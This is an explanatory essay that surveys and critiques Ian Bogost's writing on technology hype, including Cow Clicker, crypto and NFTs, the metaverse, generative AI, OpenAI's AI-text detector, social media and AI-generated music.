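# Ian Bogost's critique of the AI industry and technology hype

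## Who is Ian Bogost, and what did he argue about the metaverse and crypto?

Ian Bogost is a game designer, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis and a contributing writer at The Atlantic. Since 2021 he has published essays there on the metaverse, cryptocurrency, social media and generative AI. He asks much the same questions about each: what it does for the people who use it, and what the people selling it get.

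Bogost has worked for the magazine since 2013, according to *About Me*. He teaches film and media studies, computer science and design at Washington University, and previously spent almost 20 years at Georgia Tech. He has a doctorate in comparative literature. Before becoming a professor, he worked in the technology industry, advertising and Hollywood. He is also a founding partner of a game studio, Persuasive Games, and his past clients include Disney, Nintendo and Domino's Pizza. The latest of his 11 books, *The Small Stuff*, came out in summer 2026.

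A hype cycle is a boom in which promises and investment run ahead of what a technology does, followed by disappointment or ordinary use. The metaverse is a proposed shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets or glasses. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to reflect its plans for the metaverse. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers. Each new entry is mathematically tied to the earlier ones, so anyone can check the record without relying on a single keeper. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies run on blockchains, as do NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are tradable records that point to a digital item such as a picture. Web3 is its promoters' name for an internet built on blockchains, cryptocurrencies and NFTs. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, after training on large collections of human work. A large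 language model is the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is trained to continue text.

### Cow Clicker

Years before he wrote about the metaverse, Bogost criticized the craze for games like FarmVille, a farming game that Zynga ran on Facebook, by building one himself. Tyler (2015), in *Cows, Clicks, Ciphers, and Satire*, reports that 110 million people signed up for FarmVille in less than a year and that 31 million played daily. Players clicked on crops and animals, waited, and clicked again, and they could pay real money to speed things up. Bogost called such games "cow clickers". In July 2010, when he was due to speak against them at a New York University seminar, he made his own in three days.

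The rules Bogost describes in *Cow Clicker* took a few seconds to learn. Players got a cow, which they could click on once every six hours. They could also buy a currency called "mooney" and spend it on fancier cows or on skipping the wait.

He had four complaints about the genre, and the game demonstrates all of them. Such games turn friends into resources for players who want points and developers who need the game to spread. Bogost calls this "enframing", a term from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The games also rely on compulsion and offer little else. They require little effort, and players can pay to skip even that, which makes playing optional. Finally, they spoil players' time away from the screen by making them worry about what they are missing.

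Bogost lost control of the joke. The game drew some 50,000 players, according to Vogt's *Cow Clicker*, a report for the radio program *On the Media*. Players who understood the satire drifted away, while the rest asked for more cows. Bogost tried to sabotage the game by charging $20 for the default cow facing the other way, but people bought it. In 2011 he started a countdown clock that sped up whenever anyone played, though players could pay to add time. When it ran out that September, the cows vanished, and some players kept clicking where the cows had been.

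Bogost admitted that he felt the compulsion himself and worried about his players when he was away from the game. He also told Vogt that the players had made more of the game than he had designed. They wrote cow poetry and printed T-shirts. That is awkward for a critic who holds that a product gives its users next to nothing, because a product's design doesn't determine what people get out of it. The same difficulty applies to his later essays on much larger products.

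### Algorithms, AI and blockchain

In *The Cathedral of Computation*, an early essay for The Atlantic published in January 2015, Bogost criticized the way people talk about computers. He suggested replacing the word "algorithms" with "God" whenever somebody mentions them, to see whether the meaning changes. He thought it mostly would not. He argued that people had come to treat computation with devotion while congratulating themselves on having outgrown religion.

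Part of Bogost's case is the historical claim that people in every age explain themselves through their newest machine, and that each comparison feels like the final truth until the next machine comes along. He takes an example from the writer Nicholas Carr, who noted that people once thought of their brains as running like clockwork and now think of them as running like computers.

Bogost also points out how much the word "algorithm" leaves out. The Living Library's *The Cathedral of Computation* excerpts his example of Google Maps, which people might call an algorithm but which also depends on satellites, cars with human drivers, cameras on their roofs, privacy law and a great deal of network equipment. In this view, an algorithm is a caricature that keeps some of the logic of a complicated system and throws the rest away.

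Afflictor's *Algorithms Are Simplifications, Or Distortions* replied bluntly that such distinctions matter little to somebody whose livelihood the software is eliminating. Bogost does accept, in the conclusion quoted in Elezea's *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015), that algorithms influence the world, sometimes profoundly, and denies only that they rule it. But his argument is about metaphors, and it doesn't show how much algorithms influence the world or whom they hurt.

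In March 2017, Bogost criticized how the term "artificial intelligence" was being used in an Atlantic essay, *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*, which the news site Nextgov also ran. Companies were boasting of AI in their earnings calls, and Bogost examined several systems described as AI. Google was funding a system to spot toxic comments, but simple typos could fool it. Facebook's AI for detecting suicidal thoughts amounted to a filter that matched patterns in posts and passed them to human staff. Some commentators credited Twitter with smarter AI when it had added a few rules for hiding posts. Bogost concluded that most such systems were "just software".

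Bogost asked Charles Isbell, an AI researcher and colleague at Georgia Tech, what should count as AI. Isbell joked that AI means making computers behave as they do in the movies, then gave two conditions. The system has to learn over time as its surroundings change, and what it learns has to be interesting enough that a person would need some effort to learn it. A robot that repeats one job on a car assembly line doesn't qualify. Bogost saw merit in keeping the term for systems that meet both conditions, but also some merit in dropping it altogether. Either way, he wanted people to see Google's or Twitter's services as particular software in particular corporations.

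Davies (2017), in *The "Artificial Intelligence" Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*, answered that dismissing the term because some AI systems are feeble is like calling the word "painting" meaningless because bad paintings exist. That seems a fair objection to Bogost's title but a weaker one to his advice, since a buyer or a voter still needs to know what a product does, whatever its makers call it. Bogost's examples have aged, though, because it was easy to call a tweet filter "just software" in 2017, and it would be harder to argue the same about a program that can write an essay.

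In the third of these early essays, *Cryptocurrency Might be a Path to Authoritarianism* (May 2017), Bogost traces Bitcoin to an extreme libertarianism whose followers distrust corporations as much as governments. They want individuals to trade directly with one another, and a shared ledger appeals to them because it removes the need for a bank. Bogost summarizes the essay on his website, writing that extreme libertarians built blockchain to decentralize the power of governments and corporations, but that it could consolidate that power instead.

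He expected the reversal for several reasons. Checking Bitcoin transactions took more and more computing power, which favored large operators. The urban designer Adam Greenfield told him that two Chinese companies could control more than half of the checking, enough to manipulate the record if they worked together. Banks and governments had also begun to experiment with their own ledgers, and whoever runs such a ledger sees every payment on it.

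Bogost also discusses smart contracts, which are agreements written in code that run automatically. He imagines a car that pays for its own parking, and a parking lot that can shut the car down if the car's wallet is empty. For such contracts to work widely, locks, cars, deeds and identity papers would all have to be connected to computers, and existing institutions are in the best position to connect them. He also imagines automatic doors that won't open for people with a poor risk score. He doesn't estimate how likely these scenarios are, except to say that the authoritarian outcome was as possible as the liberating one.

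In that essay, Bogost wrote that market capitalism can turn anything into a tradable security. The messaging company Kik had announced its own cryptocurrency as a step toward freedom from the big platforms, but he compared it to the store in a company town.

### The metaverse as a company town

"The Metaverse Is Bad" appeared in The Atlantic in October 2021, a week before Facebook became Meta, when the new name was still a rumor. Bogost again starts with a word, "metaverse," which Neal Stephenson coined in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. He notes that even in the novel, readers learn little about how the place operates.

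Outside fiction, the metaverse barely existed as a product. Facebook owned Oculus, which made virtual-reality headsets, and was working on a 3-D platform called Horizon. Apple and others were spending heavily on glasses that lay computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. Such devices had been most useful in medicine, architecture and manufacturing. Bogost expected everyone else to shop and shout at people through a headset instead of a phone. The name "metaverse" made this sound more appealing, as "the cloud" does for rented disk space.

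Bogost argues that Facebook wanted a metaverse partly as an escape. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long faced criticism of the company's existing services, and Bogost compares his plan to Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's hopes of settling space, as a way to leave a mess behind. He adds that the novelists who imagined such virtual worlds meant them as warnings.

Technology companies have a commercial reason to want a metaverse. Their executives know that billions of people still spend much of their lives away from screens, buying cars, growing herbs and blowing leaves off the lawn. No company can capture all of that, but if the public accepted virtual versions of these things, whoever supplied them could charge rent. A virtual shirt costs nothing to manufacture, and the company that runs the virtual world can take a fee each time one changes hands. A metaverse also presumes that everything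 inside it works with everything else, which in Bogost's view opens the way to a single provider of it all, from entertainment and friendship to trousers and antifreeze.

Bogost compares this to a company town, where one employer owns the houses and the shop. HOLO's *Author Ian Bogost Warns of “Black Hole of Consumption”* highlights a passage in which he imagines an Amazon that has expanded to include raw materials, manufacturing, distribution and use. The Common Reader's *What the Metaverse Is and How It Will Seduce Us* sums up his view of the metaverse with the phrase "a fantasy of power and control".

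Bogost says outright that all this was unlikely to be technically feasible. He was describing what the tycoons wanted, which he thought mattered more than their chances of success. The metaverse's later troubles therefore support his doubts about feasibility but don't test his main claim, which is about motive.

He bases that claim on inference and quotes no executive about leasing out virtual trousers. In public, Zuckerberg promised a place to see friends, work, learn, play and shop. The New York Review of Books put his spending on the idea at about $10 billion a year and described his belief in it as resolute. Spending on that scale is equally consistent with an ambition to own everyone's surroundings and with sincere enthusiasm, and one person can have both.

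The title is also broader than the argument supports. Bangert's podcast *Enter the Zuckerverse* included both an interview with Bogost and a love story from Second Life, an older virtual world, told by a scholar who had spent years there. People had clearly found things they valued in such worlds. Bogost makes a strong case against a virtual world with a single owner, but a much weaker one against virtual worlds in general.

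### NFTs and the three ages of the web

In February 2022, Bogost wrote about crypto again in *The Internet Is Just Investment Banking Now*, published in The Atlantic. Twitter had just begun to let users display NFTs as profile pictures, and explained NFTs as "digital items that you own". Bogost found that explanation not very helpful and used a piece of jewelry to explain them instead.

An NFT is much like an entry on a list of valuables you draw up for insurance. If you list "grandmother's jeweled brooch", the entry refers to the brooch but is not the brooch itself. You could attach a photograph, and the entry would be useful if you had to make a claim. The difference is that an NFT sits on a blockchain, where in theory anyone can look it up.

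In the most famous NFT sale, in March 2021, the artist known as Beeple sold one at auction for $69.5 million. The buyer got a record that points to where the picture can be seen online, not the picture itself. If the file moves or the server goes down, the record no longer leads to the picture. Anyone with access to the server can alter or delete the picture, and anyone can download a copy. Owning an NFT also doesn't bring any rights to the underlying intellectual property.

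Bogost writes that paying thousands of dollars for a receipt is stupid, but that paperwork has always carried value. You own your house because a deed records that you do. A shareholder owns part of a company but cannot claim a desk at its headquarters. In *Can Art Save Crypto?*, a review of a book by the curator Domenico Quaranta, Forcier (2023) gives a precedent from art, where certificates have established since at least the 1960s who owns works that have no lasting physical form.

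The brooch leads Bogost to finance. A security is a tradable instrument that gives its holder indirect ownership of an asset. The trader cares about its future price and may have no use for the asset itself; someone who trades pork futures does not want a delivery of pork. Securitization means turning an asset, or a record of one, into such an instrument. Bogost traces its history, which began with company shares and debt. Bankers then pooled home mortgages, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and later came contracts on the weather and a bond backed by royalties from Bob Dylan's songs. Securitizing a picture of an ape is a small step from these earlier examples.

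He fits this into a history of the web in three ages.

- In the first, from the mid-1990s, companies such as Amazon and eBay moved the selling of ordinary goods online.
- In the second, from the middle of the next decade, Facebook, YouTube and others gave their services away, collected data on their users and sold advertising against their attention.
- In the third, Web3, the data becomes something to trade. Bank records, doorbell rings and fitness readings could all stand behind securities, as mortgages do.

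Bogost thought NFTs might burn out, as Beanie Babies did, but he considered a securities market for digital data more likely, and "weirder and scarier." In that market, financiers, and perhaps ordinary people too, would speculate on computer records. He ends the essay by arguing that the natural endpoint of blockchains and NFTs is for every recorded aspect of human life to serve as collateral.

The support for the second part is mostly the historical list, which helps less than it seems to. A mortgage brings in monthly payments and a song brings in royalties, but Bogost never identifies what income a record of somebody's doorbell would bring in. He replies, in effect, that belief is enough, since an NFT trader is betting that other people will keep finding value in the whole class of asset. That describes a boom well, but it is a poor reason to expect a lasting market. He also mentions that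 movie box-office futures won brief approval before a ban over fears of insider trading, so lawmakers can stop such markets when they choose to.

Bogost had better evidence on speculation. Forcier writes that the Beeple purchase appears to have been a ploy by an NFT investment firm to inflate the value of its own currency. If so, the $69.5 million price is weak evidence of what anyone thought the picture was worth. NFTs did help some people. Bogost names Jonathan Mann, who had written a song every day since losing hope of a job after the 2008 crash and began to make a living by selling the songs as NFTs. Forcier, no enthusiast, adds that many crypto investors were nonwhite and had no college degree, and that the promise of wealth mattered to people whom older institutions had shut out.

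Apart from a jab at "receipts for JPEGs" in his metaverse essay, Bogost does not compare the metaverse with Web3. Read together, though, his essays seem to describe both as ordinary commercial projects presented in grand terms. Meta promised a new universe, but he thought its aim was to collect rent. Web3's promoters talked of an internet that no single agent controlled, while their customers were mostly betting on prices. Bogost still called Web3 more honest than the web's second age, whose founders had chased wealth as hard as any banker while claiming to improve the world, because Web3 pursued wealth openly. But its promise of decentralized control was already failing, since Twitter's NFT pictures depended on OpenSea, a large marketplace and the kind of middleman that promoters had promised to do without.

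## What does he say about generative AI products and the companies that sell them?

Generative AI was harder for Bogost to criticize than the metaverse or NFTs because anyone could open ChatGPT and immediately get something out of it. In his first essays on it, he questions the value of the text it produces. He then turns to the work it creates for other people, and by 2024 he treats it as an ordinary, slightly dull part of life.

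### Convincing text

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A week later, Bogost (2022) opened *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* with solemn criticism that ChatGPT itself had written: the enthusiasm for the program was misplaced, the software didn't understand language, and its answers would be shallow. Bogost then revealed who had written the opening and added that the trick was already a cliché.

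Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer's Impression of a Know-It-All* quotes Bogost's argument that whether prose convinces people depends on where they read it. A paragraph that startles someone trying out a chatbot can look terrible in a magazine essay. Bogost also thought that professional readers had often accepted writing for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as that a student's essay existed and was competent, or that a report arrived on time. If he is right, a chatbot can earn a passing grade partly because the grade requires so little.

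Readers' reactions to the trick were a small test of this argument. A technology blogger at Pixel Envy admitted worrying during the first three paragraphs that Bogost had lost his edge, as Bogost would have predicted. But the philosopher David Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, quotes the opening three times as Bogost's own view. He uses it as an example of "logocentrism", a tradition that treats words as stand-ins for things outside language, and writing as the expression of somebody's mind. Gunkel argues instead that readers make the meaning of a text, whoever or whatever produced it.

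So his criticism applies to ChatGPT's sentences rather than to Bogost. The mistake also counts a little against Bogost, since a scholarly essay is the kind of professional setting where machine prose was supposed to look bad. The prose probably passed more easily because it appeared under a known critic's name.

Bogost's view of language models was closer to Gunkel's than Gunkel supposed. In a line quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), Bogost calls them "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones". He compares them to a strange synthesizer that samples the information, style and meaning of nearly all existing text. You can enjoy playing it without believing anything it produces. That was a fair description of a program that wrote verse on request and made up facts. It fits the later use of language models to write software less well, because people can check whether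 the code runs.

### The emoji bot and Midjourney

In January 2023, Bogost published "Generative Art Is Stupid", which judges a very simple program better than two famous ones. The simple program was the Emoji Mashup Bot, a Twitter account, already defunct by then, that combined parts of two emoji into a new one. It had once put the kissing emoji's mouth on the yawning emoji, keeping the yawner's eyes and hand. Bogost thought the result could show a bored boyfriend, a tired traveler missing somebody, or an unwelcome kiss.

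He asked Midjourney, an AI image generator, to combine the same two emoji. It returned yellow heart-shaped bodies with their tongues out, one of which seemed to be eating another tongue. ChatGPT suggested a yawning sun for a lazy day and a face looking in several directions for multitasking. Bogost found these ideas usable but bland, and the pictures Midjourney made from them were no better.

To explain the difference, he interviewed Kate Compton, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who had been making generative art for more than a decade. Her tool Tracery uses a context-free grammar, a set of templates with slots and a list of things that can fill each slot. One of Bogost's examples is an excuse: "Sorry I didn't make it to the [event]. I had [problem]." The program picks an event and a problem. The problem might be a hangnail or "a [conflict] with my [relative]", which has slots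 of its own, so the program keeps filling slots until none are left.

Someone who writes a grammar like this can know everything it can produce. If the lists hold five events, three simple problems, four conflicts and six relatives, there are 3 + (4 × 6) = 27 possible problems and 5 × 27 = 135 possible excuses. Writing the lists requires thinking about what an excuse is and which parts of it can vary. Compton told Bogost that this effort was the point. She hopes for "the tiny, somewhat stupid version" of a subject and doesn't try to make her programs masters of it.

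Bogost thought that products like ChatGPT, which he called everything generators, no longer let users see the theory behind their output. A user can't tell what theory of emoji ChatGPT is working from, and asking it for one only produces more generated text. He compared using it to throwing a coin into a wishing well and pulling up a bucket that might hold kelp or a puppy. Compton's programs are more like a capsule-toy machine, where the customer knows roughly what will come out.

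The emoji contest was hardly fair. Bogost chose a task the bot was built to do, and he conceded that better prompts might have helped its rivals. The bot also combined parts that professional designers had already drawn in a matching style, so some of the charm he credits to the method came from their work. His comparison does show that a narrow tool can be more expressive than a general one, but his further claim that nobody really wants a tool that can make anything has held up badly. The chatbots people adopted in the following years were general ones, and their users seem to have liked being able to ask for a recipe and a cover letter in the same place.

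He was more perceptive about the business. He guessed that the everything generators might become middleware, a layer inside other companies' more specialized products. He also rejected the idea that AI would simply end expertise and labor, because the tools would need new kinds of both.

### The work of checking

That last point became the subject of "ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone", from February 2023. OpenAI had just released a program for detecting AI-written text. In Bogost's view, the company had created a problem and then offered a flawed remedy that everyone else had to find time to use.

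Bogost began with the extra work ChatGPT creates for teachers. *Labor Saving Technology That Creates More Work*, a post by the political scientist James Joyner on the blog Outside the Beltway, quotes his essay at length. The provost at Washington University had emailed all the faculty about ChatGPT, and the university had held a roundtable. This came on top of budget cuts, broken classroom equipment and attendance rules that had kept changing since the pandemic. Teachers who never used the AI-text detector would still have to debate whether it was ethical to share students' work with OpenAI, change their lesson plans, and read the emails about the new procedures.

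Bogost connected this to what he had named "hyperemployment" almost a decade earlier. Laptops and phones let people take work home. Software also lets employers give everyone a share of jobs that specialists used to do full time, so office workers now handle their own purchasing and accounting and do a bit of marketing on social media. He expected AI to add the job of working out whether a person had written something. A manager who hired a contractor would have to check for AI text, and there would be a meeting about checking and perhaps a compulsory webinar. He concluded that most people would more likely end up working for AI than getting help from it.

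OpenAI's own account of its detector supports much of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company built it by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a human and one by an AI. The company then set a high confidence threshold for labeling a text as likely AI-written. On a set of difficult English texts, the detector caught 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and users could evade it by editing the AI's output.

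A hypothetical class that hands in 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, illustrates what OpenAI's two rates would mean for a teacher.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 5.2 | 14.8 | 20 |
| Written by students | 7.2 | 72.8 | 80 |
| Total | 12.4 | 87.6 | 100 |

The detector flags about 12 essays, and about seven of those are by honest students, so an accusation based on a flag alone would be wrong 58 percent of the time. The essays without a flag aren't much safer to trust, since 17 percent of them are by AI, compared with 20 percent of the whole pile. Spending half an hour on each flagged essay would take the teacher about six hours, more than half of it on students who had done nothing wrong, and some 15 AI essays would still get through.

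The result depends on how common cheating is. At these rates, a flag would be more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 26 percent of the essays. Real essays might also be easier to judge than OpenAI's test texts, because the detector generally did better on longer passages.

OpenAI warned people not to use its detector as their main basis for a decision, only as a complement to other methods. It can't save teachers much work if they always have to check its results another way. The company also asked teachers, parents and students to fill in a feedback form, a task Bogost doesn't include in his list of chores.

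The detector was free, so OpenAI was "selling" a remedy only in a loose sense. The company said it wanted to learn whether such imperfect tools were useful. It withdrew the detector on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy. Bogost had been right about the tool, and teachers still had the problem it was supposed to solve.

His wider claim about work is harder to judge, partly because the essay doesn't separate the claim that AI creates new tasks, including for people who don't use it, from the claim that these tasks take more time than AI saves. In Outside the Beltway, Joyner offers some precedents, including word processors, which made typing easier. Organizations then got rid of most of their typists, so professors and Marine colonels now type and format their own documents. But a commenter on the post describes a better trade-off. Her company used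 slightly more paper after it began submitting proposals online, but staff no longer had to haul boxes of binders to distant offices early in the morning. Another commenter doubted that most businesses would care who or what had written a monthly status report, as long as it served its purpose. If they don't, much of the checking that Bogost predicted for offices won't be necessary.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard provide better evidence in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and again in 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how workers' outcomes changed depending on whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it.

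Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of the workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Some teachers, for example, spent time trying to detect ChatGPT in homework. This is very close to what Bogost described. But users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

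So the first claim holds for a minority of workers, and these figures don't support the second. Official records could miss the unpaid evening work that hyperemployment refers to. The surveys also ended in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Those agents could save far more time than a chatbot, but they also produce far more work that someone has to check.

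### From novelty to routine

In March 2023, Bogost returned to the idea of AI as an ingredient in other products with "We Programmed ChatGPT Into This Article". OpenAI had begun to let other companies connect their software to ChatGPT, and The Atlantic tried it out inside the essay. The middleware Bogost had guessed at in January had arrived, and he expected AI text to appear throughout ordinary software, often where nobody had felt a need for it. Microsoft announced an AI assistant for its Office programs that same month, as he had expected in his essay about extra work.

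By April 2024, when Bogost published "AI Has Lost Its Magic", the delight he had found in early chatbots had given way to what he called "workable mediocrity". His boredom suggested to him that AI was catching on, not that the boom was failing, because he thought people stop marveling at a technology once it becomes part of their routine.

This is quite a change from December 2022, when he stressed how bad the text looked in a professional setting. Still, the two essays are more consistent than their titles suggest. He had already said that teachers and managers often accept writing because it is there and looks competent, and software that reliably produces mediocre text can meet that standard. By August 2026 he saw a more hopeful use for the technology, arguing in *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?* that AI could help people look away from their screens (Bogost, 2026).

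Boredom is weak evidence of adoption, though, because people also get bored with things just before they give them up, as many players of Bogost's own game Cow Clicker did. Distinguishing adoption from abandonment requires knowing whether people keep using the product after the novelty wears off, which a critic's boredom doesn't show.

### Artificial general intelligence

Bogost replied most directly to the promises of AI companies in "Generative Art Is Stupid". He quoted OpenAI's stated ambition to build artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI and was reportedly discussing another $10 billion, and Bogost asked whether all that money was going toward a bad idea. He called the dream of such a machine silly and hubristic, and concluded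 that an infinitely intelligent machine able to make anything would be useless.

Bogost's reasons come from art, where Compton's pleasure in building a small, odd program is a good reason to build one. They are much weaker against a definition based on paid work. A company with 500 invoices to process wants them processed and has no interest in a rapport with the software. Bogost gives reasons to think a general machine would be an unsatisfying creative partner, but he doesn't show that nobody could build such a machine or that it wouldn't make money.

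Bogost has said little in these essays and talks about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. The subject came up in July 2026, when Nick Dirks, the head of the New York Academy of Sciences, interviewed him on stage. Fetty (2026), in *Focusing on “the Experience of Doing Things”*, reports that Dirks brought up superintelligence and whether machines will take over from humans. In the reply that Fetty records, Bogost talked about representation. He said that a language model's output is a particular take on the world, and that it affects how people experience the world through it. That view about culture doesn't indicate how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is.

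## How does he think online life got worse, and what part does AI play?

Bogost traces much of what people now blame on AI to changes that came before ChatGPT. In his account, online life went wrong when companies encouraged everyone to speak to everyone else, and streaming had turned music into background noise well before anybody could generate a song with AI. Yet by 2026 he thought AI might repair a little of the damage.

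### From social networks to social media

The Atlantic published Bogost's "The Age of Social Media Is Ending" in November 2022, when Elon Musk had just taken over Twitter and Meta was laying off 11,000 people. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after the article appeared.

Bogost objects to using "social network" and "social media" as synonyms. A social network connects people who mostly know each other or have an acquaintance in common. He compares it to a Rolodex, which goes unused until its owner needs somebody. When he started a game studio in 2003, he found its first deal through his LinkedIn contacts. Social media uses the same connections to broadcast posts to as many people as possible, including strangers.

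He dates the change to around 2009, between the arrival of the smartphone and the launch of Instagram. Facebook began pushing users to share articles and videos by strangers, and Twitter added a retweet button. TikTok later took this furthest, since its users can ignore their contacts and watch whatever an algorithm picks. The date is approximate at best, since Bogost also says Twitter, launched in 2006, was probably the first true social-media site, and he remembers a man at a 2005 conference fretting that he was "so behind" on Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

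Bogost blames scale for the damage. Social media companies found that emotionally charged posts spread furthest, which favored offensive and fraudulent ones. Investors wanted growth, so the companies kept seeking more users and posts. Users then adopted the same values, and came to think that they deserved a large audience and that anyone they could reach owed them a reply. Bogost sees this as the result of ordinary use, so removing the worst users wouldn't fix it.

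His evidence for the gravest harms is a few cases. He blames YouTube for radicalizing the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and conspiracy theorists for radicalizing the Pizzagate believers. We can't tell from these cases how often such radicalization happens among billions of users, or what the same people would have done without the internet.

In 2022 Bogost expected giving up social media to be about as hard as giving up smoking. A decade earlier, in a passage that Blanc (2012) quotes, he had likened checking a phone at the dinner table to smoking in 1965, meaning that everybody did it. He was now more interested in how Americans had stopped smoking, which took decades of regulation, public campaigns, shaming and changes in taste. He doubted that they would have quit just because cigarettes might kill them.

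The comparison with smoking works well for how long quitting might take, but less well for what people lose by quitting. A smoker who quits can keep their friends, but someone who leaves the one place where a group makes its plans may lose touch with the group. Bogost accepts that the fall of Twitter would be tragic for people who depend on it for news or company.

### Fewer posts, smaller audiences

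He had proposed a remedy a year earlier, in *People Aren't Meant to Talk This Much* (October 2021). He starts from the psychologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can have meaningful relationships with about 150 people, and intimate ones with perhaps five to 15. Bogost notes that critics have questioned the number, but he relies only on the general idea that such a limit exists. Before the internet, the largest audience most people ever addressed was a wedding reception or a company meeting.

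Bogost's colleague Adrienne LaFrance calls the size of the big platforms "megascale", and he proposes "downscale" in response. A service might let people post only once a day or once a month, show a post to a fixed number of readers, or delete it after an hour or once it has traveled a certain distance. He asks why people who accept Twitter's 280-character limit without complaint would never accept a limit of 280 readers.

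He prefers this to the usual remedies. Moderators remove posts after the harm has begun, and the work traumatizes them. Breaking up Facebook would probably just separate it from Instagram and WhatsApp, each of which would still have an enormous audience. Automated filters weren't discerning enough in 2021, and Bogost complained that companies were fighting misinformation with the same machine learning that caused it. So AI was part of the problem before chatbots arrived, as the software that sorts and recommends posts.

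A limit on a post's readers would have to apply to every copy of the post. If 280 people see it and each can pass it on to 280 others, the second round alone can reach 78,400 people. Bogost wants to limit both a post's first audience and its later spread. But the same limit would slow a tsunami warning or a dissident's video, both of which he mentioned in 2022 as things social media carries well.

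His best precedent is Google+, which asked users to sort their contacts into circles such as family and colleagues. Paul Adams, whose research at Google shaped it, knew from sociology that people talk mostly to the same few others. People should also be warier of what they hear from slight acquaintances, but a feed makes a stranger's post look much like a sister's. Bogost says the service didn't survive long enough to show its advantages. But Google kept it going for years, and its failure could equally mean that most people didn't want what it offered. Bogost also admits that people still behave badly on Nextdoor, which restricts them to their own neighborhoods.

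By November 2022 he had less faith in redesign. He wrote that nobody could make social media good, and he hoped it would wither away and the older social networks would remain.

In March 2024 he added another cause in "Social Media Is Not What Killed the Web", subtitled "Better browsers made things worse". A passage on the history site Bunk describes how he used an emulator to revisit the web of the 1990s. Pages loaded slowly over a modem, so people chose their clicks carefully, and links they had already followed turned purple to help them find their way. The computer stayed in one part of the house, and people didn't spend the whole day online.

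Bogost is only partly nostalgic about this, because the text was tiny and he had to keep clicking a scroll bar. He suspects that such interruptions wore away people's concentration even then. Judging by his memories, faster connections seem as much to blame as better browsers. Still, these memories complicate his earlier diagnosis, because if effortless browsing is harmful in itself, smaller audiences would solve only part of the problem.

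### Did social media end?

Bogost hedged his forecast that social media would end. He opens the 2022 essay by saying that the end had never seemed more plausible and might come soon, but closes it by saying that it would come "not soon, and not easily". One Man and His Blog's *Social media isn’t dead* (2022) objected that people would find new ways of connecting and were already doing so.

Ingram writes in *The social web is dying. Is that a good thing?* that Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) still have plenty of posts, but that he finds few people there whom he recognizes or wants to spend time with. Bogost said on a TWiT podcast in April 2026 that he still has to deal with online responses to every article he writes, from people who expect him to join in (*Intelligent Machines 867 transcript*).

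His description of the change has held up better than his title. In *Where Has Social Media Gone?*, the scholar danah boyd (2026) writes that her students have never known social media without recommended posts and endless scrolling, or a version in which people cared more about sharing with friends than about becoming influencers. She calls the result "parasocial media", after the one-sided attachment that audiences form to performers. Mariani (2025), in *How We Became Captives Of Social Media*, likewise describes a move from social networking to AI-enhanced entertainment feeds.

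If they are right, almost the reverse of what Bogost wanted has happened. He hoped the broadcasting would end and the friendships underneath it would survive, but the broadcasting has continued and friends have become harder to find in it. Some of those friendships may have moved to private group chats, which would suit him, but people there are less visible to critics and scholars.

### The Velvet Sundown

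In summer 2025, Bogost drove from Chicago to Madison, Wisconsin, listening to a psychedelic-rock band that apparently didn't exist. The Velvet Sundown had released two albums in a month, with a third on the way, and had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, more than the jazz saxophonist Cannonball Adderley. Briefly's *What Is Culture in the Age of A.I.?* reports that the band's Spotify biography later described it as a "synthetic music project" under human creative direction.

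Bogost thought the music was neither good nor bad. In *Nobody Cares If Music Is Real Anymore*, published that July, he argues that it didn't need to be either, because streaming had made music "anodyne" long before generative AI. People put it on while they cook, drive or work, and much of it might as well have come from a machine already. Manual do Usuário quotes a later line in which he calls this "second-order music listening", which means experiencing the idea of listening to music.

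Liberties' *Slop Demos* supports Bogost's account of the history. It describes "functional music", designed as a texture for regulating mood or getting work done, and connects it to playlists that play songs without a break between them. Listeners who no longer notice where songs begin and end probably won't notice who made them.

Bogost discussed the band again in July 2026, in his public conversation at the New York Academy of Sciences. Fetty reports that he asked whether AI will ruin culture and answered that "the table was already set" for some of the changes. On this view, AI succeeds where people have already lowered their expectations. He had made a similar point in 2022 about how little readers expect of student essays and office reports.

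The audience figure shows that many people tried the music, but not that they were indifferent to what it was. A monthly listener may have played one song once, and a suspected AI band attracts curious people, including journalists. The fuss over the band's identity suggests that some listeners cared a good deal.

A more serious problem is that the argument conflicts with Bogost's own views about scale. He holds that infinite free posting changed the nature of communication by greatly increasing the amount of it. He said much the same about AI in April 2026, telling TWiT that its answers differ in kind from Google's partly because they come faster and people ask more questions. By that reasoning, a large enough supply of synthetic music should change listening too, even if playlists were already dull.

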